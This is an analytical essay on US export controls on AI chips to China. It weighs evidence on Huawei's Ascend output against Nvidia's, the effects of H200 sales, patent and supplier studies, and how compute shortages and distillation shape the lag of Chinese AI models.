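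News about Huawei rarely settles the dispute over export controls, because each side can interpret almost any result as support for its position. If Huawei improves, supporters of the controls blame leaks and ask for stricter rules, while opponents conclude that the rules have failed. It would be more useful to know Huawei's total output as a share of Nvidia's and whether Huawei still depends on what Washington withholds.

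### The argument that controls protect Huawei

Opponents of the chip bans argue that the bans help Chinese suppliers. While Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's chips, few had reason to put up with Huawei's early Ascend chips. Now that the bans have removed the better choice, Chinese companies pay Huawei, report its chips' faults and write software for them, which makes the next generation better. Meanwhile, American companies lose sales that would have paid for research. Opponents expect China to end up with a complete chip industry whose products it can export and Washington can't restrict.

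*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, published in 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, makes this case and quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang: "China is right behind us. We're very, very close." Later that year Huang said China was "nanoseconds" behind. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, replied that Nvidia was worth $4 trillion because nobody was that close. McGuire adds that a policy of selling China anything slightly better than its own best chip gives American companies a reason to exaggerate how good Chinese chips are.

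ITIF's evidence is a bigger problem. It cites the Ascend 910B and 910C as proof that Huawei responded to the controls by moving production to mainland China. TechInsights later found TSMC dies in the 910C, and SemiAnalysis concluded that TSMC had made most 910Bs as well. Much of the progress that ITIF blames on the controls therefore came from Huawei evading them. ITIF also calls the H20 comparable to the H100, although it has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power.

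The claim that customers help Huawei improve is stronger. DeepSeek's work on software for Ascends is the kind of help that opponents of the bans predicted, and DeepSeek would have had less reason to do it with unlimited Nvidia chips. But more customers can't make up for a shortage of memory, and Huawei already sells nearly every chip it can build.

Beijing could also have protected Huawei without American controls. McGuire points out that Beijing can reserve enough of the market to ensure buyers for every chip Chinese companies make, and let Nvidia supply the rest. Even before TSMC cut Huawei off, the Communist Party had told government agencies to replace foreign technology. When Washington reopened sales of the H20 and then the H200, Beijing blocked or rationed purchases. The controls probably made Huawei's protected market larger, but lifting them would no longer end that protection.

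Brookings largely accepts this. It considers the Chinese market lost and is more concerned about other countries. It opposes extending chip controls to them, shutting Chinese AI models out of Western markets, and keeping American and allied companies from buying Chinese memory. It argues that each of these would isolate American companies without holding China back. Its case against controls on other countries is weaker for those that have served as routes for smuggling and rented computing.

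The claim that the controls deprive US companies of research money doesn't fit Nvidia. China provided 20 to 25 percent of its revenue before the controls, according to McGuire, and between August and October 2026 its licensed sales to China equaled about 2 percent of its data center revenue. But Nvidia has more willing customers than chips, so it can sell elsewhere. The claim fits makers of chipmaking equipment better because they have fewer other places to sell, yet ITIF wants to keep the controls on the most advanced equipment.

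### Whether the controls sped up Chinese innovation

China's plans for a domestic chip industry are older than any of these controls. By ITIF's count, the government created a national chip fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014, before Washington listed Huawei. It added funds of 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second fund was 47 percent larger than the first and the third was 69 percent larger than the second, so spending grew somewhat faster after the controls, but from a high starting point. Miller, whom ITIF quotes, thinks China has probably spent the equivalent of the American CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chipmaking, almost every year since 2014.

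The controls seem to have changed how Beijing supports its chip industry more than whether it does. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls*, the CSIS paper by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, reports that Beijing used to spend mainly on factories because it assumed it could keep buying Western technology. It now funds much more research of its own.

Angela Zhang, a law professor, went further and called China's gains in AI efficiency "a direct response" to the restrictions. Gregory Allen of CSIS has three objections:

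- American and Chinese labs were all trying to save computing power already, since it saves money. DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, was working on efficient computing before the controls existed.
- Zhang's argument ignores how far China would have got with unlimited chips. Allen thinks it might already be ahead of the United States in AI.
- Nvidia can't make enough chips for everyone, so those it didn't sell to China went to other customers, mostly American.

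The first objection is right about the amount of effort but understates how much the controls redirected it. DeepSeek's methods were especially useful on the H800, whose links to other chips Nvidia had slowed to comply with American rules. Huawei's huge supernodes and its version of the 950 with slower memory are also ways around shortages. Such workarounds can be clever and still leave a company worse off than if it could have bought the missing part.

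Access to EUV lithography would probably have made the largest difference to what China could have built without the controls. Industry sources told Allen that in early 2020 ASML was about to ship EUV machines to China, and that SMIC planned to develop its process with European research centers such as Imec. With those machines, SMIC could have had several years of practice with EUV by now. ASML's chief executive has said the ban will leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West.

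On this evidence, the controls have left China with weaker AI chips, but probably stronger makers of memory and chipmaking tools, than it would otherwise have. Chinese factories would have had little reason to try unproven local machines if they could have ordered any foreign one. Whether the controls have benefited the United States overall depends on how soon Chinese suppliers can replace foreign ones.

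### What company and patent records show

Statistical studies can test parts of this account. The most detailed is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), by economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts. They matched all 732 Chinese companies and institutions on three American control lists to records of who supplies whom. Each time BIS listed a Chinese company, they compared its American suppliers with American exporters to China in the same industry and size group whose customers BIS had not listed. The comparison ran from three years before the listing to three years after.

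The suppliers cut more ties than the law required. They ended relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists 50 to 75 percent more often than the comparison group did, and started 60 to 68 percent fewer new relationships in China. They didn't make up for this by finding more customers in the United States or allied countries.

The suppliers' shares immediately fell 2.5 percent relative to what would be expected from the market's overall movement, a loss of $857 million for the average company and $130 billion in total. Revenue, profits and employment also fell, but investment didn't fall significantly.

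The listed Chinese companies replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones and bought more from foreign suppliers that the controls didn't cover. This is the best statistical evidence that controls create business for domestic rivals. But Crosignani and colleagues counted relationships and sales, so a new Chinese supplier counts as a replacement even if its product is worse.

The study covers listings from many industries, and its share-price data end in 2022, just as the first China-wide AI chip controls began. Its finding that suppliers struggled to find other customers may not apply to Nvidia during a worldwide shortage. A loss to shareholders also doesn't make a security policy a mistake. Crosignani and colleagues cite a model by Liu and co-authors in which broad chip restrictions could raise American welfare.

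*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications in technical fields that American restrictions affected with those in fields that they didn't. In the restricted fields, American applications in China fell 12 to 40 percent, while applications there by Chinese companies and by other foreigners did not fall significantly. Chinese applications in the United States dropped 9 to 40 percent relative to Chinese applications at the European and world patent offices.

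The study suggests that Chinese companies that had counted on selling in the United States lost some of their incentive to innovate. This is only weak evidence against Zhang's argument, which predicts the opposite. Companies apply for patents where they expect to do business, so a drop in applications may reflect lost markets more than fewer inventions. A chipmaker that works around American controls also has good reasons to keep its methods secret rather than patent them.

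### Phones, solar panels and payment cards

People who expect Huawei to catch up often point to its phones. Before 2020 it seemed about to overtake Apple in China, and after losing TSMC it needed only three years to return to the high end of the market. CSIS reports that its Pura 70 phones of 2024 had 33 components from China and only five from abroad. Huawei's Ascend AI chips come from the same foundry as its current phone chips and have the same loyal home market.

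Huawei's phones are good evidence that it can recover from a shortage of parts, but they are a weak guide to how quickly it can match Nvidia's total output. A phone buyer can be happy with a processor that is several years behind, because the camera, the screen and the brand matter too. The Kirin 9050 Pro has a little over half the single-core score of Apple's chip and still works well in an expensive phone. An AI lab gets less training done if its chips are half as fast, and it needs thousands of them to work together. Large AI dies are also much harder to make than small phone dies.

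China's success in solar panels and batteries is the more worrying precedent for the United States. In both industries China began behind, used subsidies and a huge home market to expand, and cut costs as it gained experience. Beijing is trying much the same with chips. Schneider answers that China faced weak or uninterested Western competitors in those industries, whereas Huawei has to catch a company that investors all over the world are funding heavily. Nvidia and TSMC are also gaining experience from much larger volumes than Huawei and SMIC.

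The other difference is that solar and battery makers could buy production equipment from abroad while they learned to build their own. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, which McGuire counts among the most complicated machines ever made. BYD, China's leading maker of electric cars, produces its own batteries and has its own ships, but McGuire notes that many of its cars still need 4 nm chips, which China can't yet make.

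UnionPay, the payment-card network that Brookings uses as its comparison, had an easier task than Huawei. Nobody kept it from buying computers or network equipment, and it could improve its service simply by handling more payments. China also chose on its own to shut foreign companies out of UnionPay's market, which counts against the idea that American controls created Huawei's protected market. The example shows how patient Beijing can be, but it is little help in estimating how long it takes to build an EUV machine.

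Supporters of controls also have a favorite precedent, the Western restrictions on technology for the Soviet Union. CSIS considers it a poor match. Much of the technology restricted then, such as aircraft engines, was large and changed slowly, and the United States sold the Soviets little besides grain. China, by contrast, is a major trading partner with strong research of its own. Of the goods restricted today, lithography machines are the most like those of the Cold War, and the controls on them have held up best.

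### What three million H200s would add

When Trump approved the H200 for sale to China in December 2025, McGuire estimated how much a large reopening of chip sales would matter. He assumed that Nvidia would sell China three million H200s in 2026, about 9 percent of the computing power it would produce that year, and 4.5 million in 2027, about 3 percent. He used his highest forecast of Huawei's production to avoid exaggerating the effect.

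The 2026 shipment alone would exceed what he expected China to be able to make in any year before 2028 or 2029. If it were split equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, each company would get 750,000 chips, enough to build a data center almost three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus, then the largest in operation.

The sales would narrow the gap from both ends if the chips would otherwise have gone to customers elsewhere. In millions of H100e, Nvidia's total on McGuire's assumptions is

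3 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 33.

Huawei's generous case for 2026 is 1.31 million. Nvidia's customers outside China would then have

33 ÷ 1.31 ≈ 25 times

as much new computing power as Huawei's customers. Moving three million H200s to China changes the ratio to

(33 − 3) ÷ (1.31 + 3) ≈ 7 times.

Nvidia's actual licensed sales to China between May and October 2026 came to less than $3.4 billion. At an assumed $20,000 per chip, that is at most 170,000 chips, or less than 6 percent of three million. Beijing's import permits and American volume caps both limited sales. McGuire's calculation is still useful for measuring what a full reopening would be worth, but it does not describe the effect of the H200 decision well.

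The Trump administration's main reply to such calculations was that sales keep China dependent. Brookings describes the idea as getting Chinese companies hooked on weaker Nvidia chips so that they wouldn't bother to develop good ones. The argument has some merit, because a lab that writes everything in CUDA has to redo work when it switches to Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei improves more slowly when leading labs don't use its chips.

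But a buyer who expects to be cut off will prepare for it, and Chinese buyers have reason to expect this because Washington banned the H20 about a year after Nvidia began selling it in quantity. McGuire points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a 2026 podcast with the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby, that dependence also gives little immediate leverage once the chips have arrived, because they keep working for years. If a Chinese lab instead rents chips from an American cloud company, Washington can order the company to stop at once.

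Renting computing power to China is therefore a better way to keep it dependent than selling it chips, provided that cloud companies know who their customers are. In 2026 Washington did the reverse, making licenses for H200 sales easier to get in January and restricting rented computing in November.

### How a chip gap becomes a model gap

If Huawei's output is so small, it may seem odd that Chinese models are only months behind. One reason is that AI progress is so fast that even a large shortage of computing power produces a fairly short delay. Allen cites estimates by Epoch AI that the computing power available for AI grows 4.6 times a year, while better algorithms make the same amount of computing go three times as far. Together these improve the leader's position by

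4.6 × 3 = 13.8 times a year.

Suppose a follower learns the same methods but always has R times less computing power. It will reach the leader's current level after L years, where

13.8^L = R, or L = ln R ÷ ln 13.8.

| The leader's advantage in computing power | The follower's lag |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months |
| 4 times | 6 months |
| 7 times | 9 months |
| 25 times | 15 months |
| 50 times | 18 months |
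| 100 times | 21 months |

This rough model assumes that both sides put the same share of their chips into training, that the follower learns new methods immediately, and that the growth rates of early 2025 still hold. If AI is now improving faster, the same shortage causes a shorter delay, but each month of delay means a larger difference in ability.

Huawei's output, about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, would by itself put Chinese models about 15 months behind. Doubling that output would shorten the lag by only three months. McGuire's three million H200s, which would cut the ratio from 25 to 7, would shorten it by about six months.

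The actual gap in 2026 seems to have been smaller than 15 months. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Zhipu, led a ranking for coding by AI agents. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent.

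Small percentage gaps between test scores can hide sizable differences, because the scores have a ceiling. If one model scores 95 out of 100 and another 92, the gap is about 3 percent, but the second makes 60 percent more mistakes. Estimates in months are easier to interpret. Mallaby spoke of a lag of three to six months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months.

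In the table, lags of three to nine months correspond to having two to seven times as much computing power, far below 25 times. Chinese labs make up much of the difference with Nvidia chips that they bought earlier, smuggled in or rented abroad. American companies also divide their chips among several competing labs and use many of the chips to serve customers.

Distillation, in which a lab trains its model on a stronger model's answers, probably accounts for another part. It saves the lab some of the work of discovering how to produce such answers. Allen found quite strong evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, since DeepSeek's early releases often identified themselves as ChatGPT. Reuters reported in November that Chinese labs were using the method more widely and that it could weaken the chip controls (Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*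 (2026)).

Allen's worst case is that AI resembles the drug industry, where inventing a product costs billions and copying it costs little. Chip controls would then do less to protect the American lead in models, though they would still limit how many people a copied model could serve. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that the American lab Anthropic blamed unauthorized distillation for the shrinking gap and asked for tighter export controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in tighter controls because it competes with the labs it wants to restrict, while Nvidia would profit from looser ones.

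Late 2026 is the first test of what happens when several of these sources are restricted at once. The November rule restricted rented chips while OpenAI and Anthropic were making distillation harder. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both as attacks on methods that Chinese labs had long relied on. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), these measures were delaying models including Zhipu's GLM-5.5.

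The report appeared a week after the rule took effect, and existing customers' data centers didn't need licenses until February. Any delay before the report probably came more from the limits on distillation, or from labs preparing for the rule, than from chips the labs had lost.

Moonshot, another leading Chinese lab, usually releases a major model every six months and expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). If its pace depends mainly on computing power, at least half of the computing power it uses for new models must be abroad. For such a lab, access to foreign data centers currently matters more than Huawei's next Ascend chip.

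Cutting Chinese labs off from every source of chips except Huawei would still give American labs only a limited lead. If Huawei's output also fell to 1 or 2 percent of Nvidia's, as McGuire forecast for 2027, Chinese labs would be 18 to 21 months behind, according to the table. Allen, relying on judgment, doubts that even the strictest controls could keep American labs more than one or two years ahead.

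### Whether wide use matters more than the frontier

Mallaby supported the controls in 2022 but now doubts them. He argues that a lead of three to six months matters less than how quickly companies and armed forces put AI to use, since building it into real work can take longer than that. McGuire agrees that this may be true of a short lead, but he thinks no advantage in using AI could overcome a lead of 18 to 24 months. He expects the controls to have more effect as training grows more expensive. He also notes that if the United States and China had equally good models and China put them to use faster, China would be ahead.

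A lag of a few months behind the best American models probably matters little to a factory inspecting parts or a bank sorting documents. It can matter a great deal in computer security, where a slightly better model may find a weakness that the other side's model missed. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees China's strength in its dozens of capable labs, any of which can change what AI costs. These labs give China an advantage in spreading AI, which it would keep despite a modest lag.

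Using AI widely takes a lot of chips, though. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that focusing on which country has the best model misses the larger American advantage in total computing power. If two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times the computing power can run many more copies. RAND estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Military use adds to the demand. McGuire expects that thousands of drones constantly querying an AI model would need very large data centers.

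This weakens the Brookings case, because a country needs more foreign chips to spread AI through its economy than to train one excellent model. Cheaper models and plentiful electricity help China only as far as its supply of chips allows.

### What the United States does with the time

Allen expects controls only to slow China, and he draws a more modest conclusion than McGuire from the same evidence. He wants the United States to use the delay to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, and then use that success to gain more lasting advantages. He considers strict rules with large loopholes and weak enforcement the worst policy, because they have nearly all the drawbacks of a strict policy and none of the benefits. When he wrote in early 2025, BIS had fewer than 600 employees to enforce export controls on every kind of product.

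His argument assumes that AGI will arrive while the US still leads, and that a lead of a year or two is long enough to secure an advantage China can't soon copy. Neither is certain. Brookings quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who thought the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 suited a world in which "transformative AI emerges within 3–5 years". If transformative AI takes longer, China has more time to build what it can't buy. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), an AFP report, cites experts who expect the latest restrictions to leave Chinese labs with fewer chips now and to strengthen China's push to make its own.

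In a CSIS paper, Shivakumar and his colleagues put less hope in a single breakthrough. They call controls "at best a short-term palliative" and want to use the time gained for public research, training engineers and supporting Western chipmakers. The CHIPS Act authorized $280 billion for research and manufacturing, but new factories take years to build. Crosignani and colleagues also recommend measures to raise domestic demand for the products that companies can no longer sell to China.

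How soon someone expects powerful AI affects which controls look most valuable. Withholding a chip today can delay a Chinese model within a year or two. Withholding a lithography machine takes longer to have an effect, because a factory would have needed time to install it, learn to use it and make chips with it, but the effect lasts much longer. Someone who expects AGI by 2029 therefore has more reason to restrict finished chips and rented computing, while someone who expects it later has more reason to restrict chipmaking equipment.

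People on opposite sides of the debate agree most about controls on chipmaking equipment. McGuire calls these controls the foundation of the whole policy and wants them tightened. ITIF, which opposes the broad chip bans, would keep the restrictions on the most advanced machines because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." There is less agreement about extending the restrictions to the older machines that ASML still sells to China.

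In 2026 Washington partly tried ITIF's approach of selling chips while restricting chipmaking machines. It licensed the H200 but kept its controls on EUV machines and HBM. Beijing kept pushing companies toward Huawei's Ascend chips, so the sales gave China some useful computing power but little reason to slow its own chip program.
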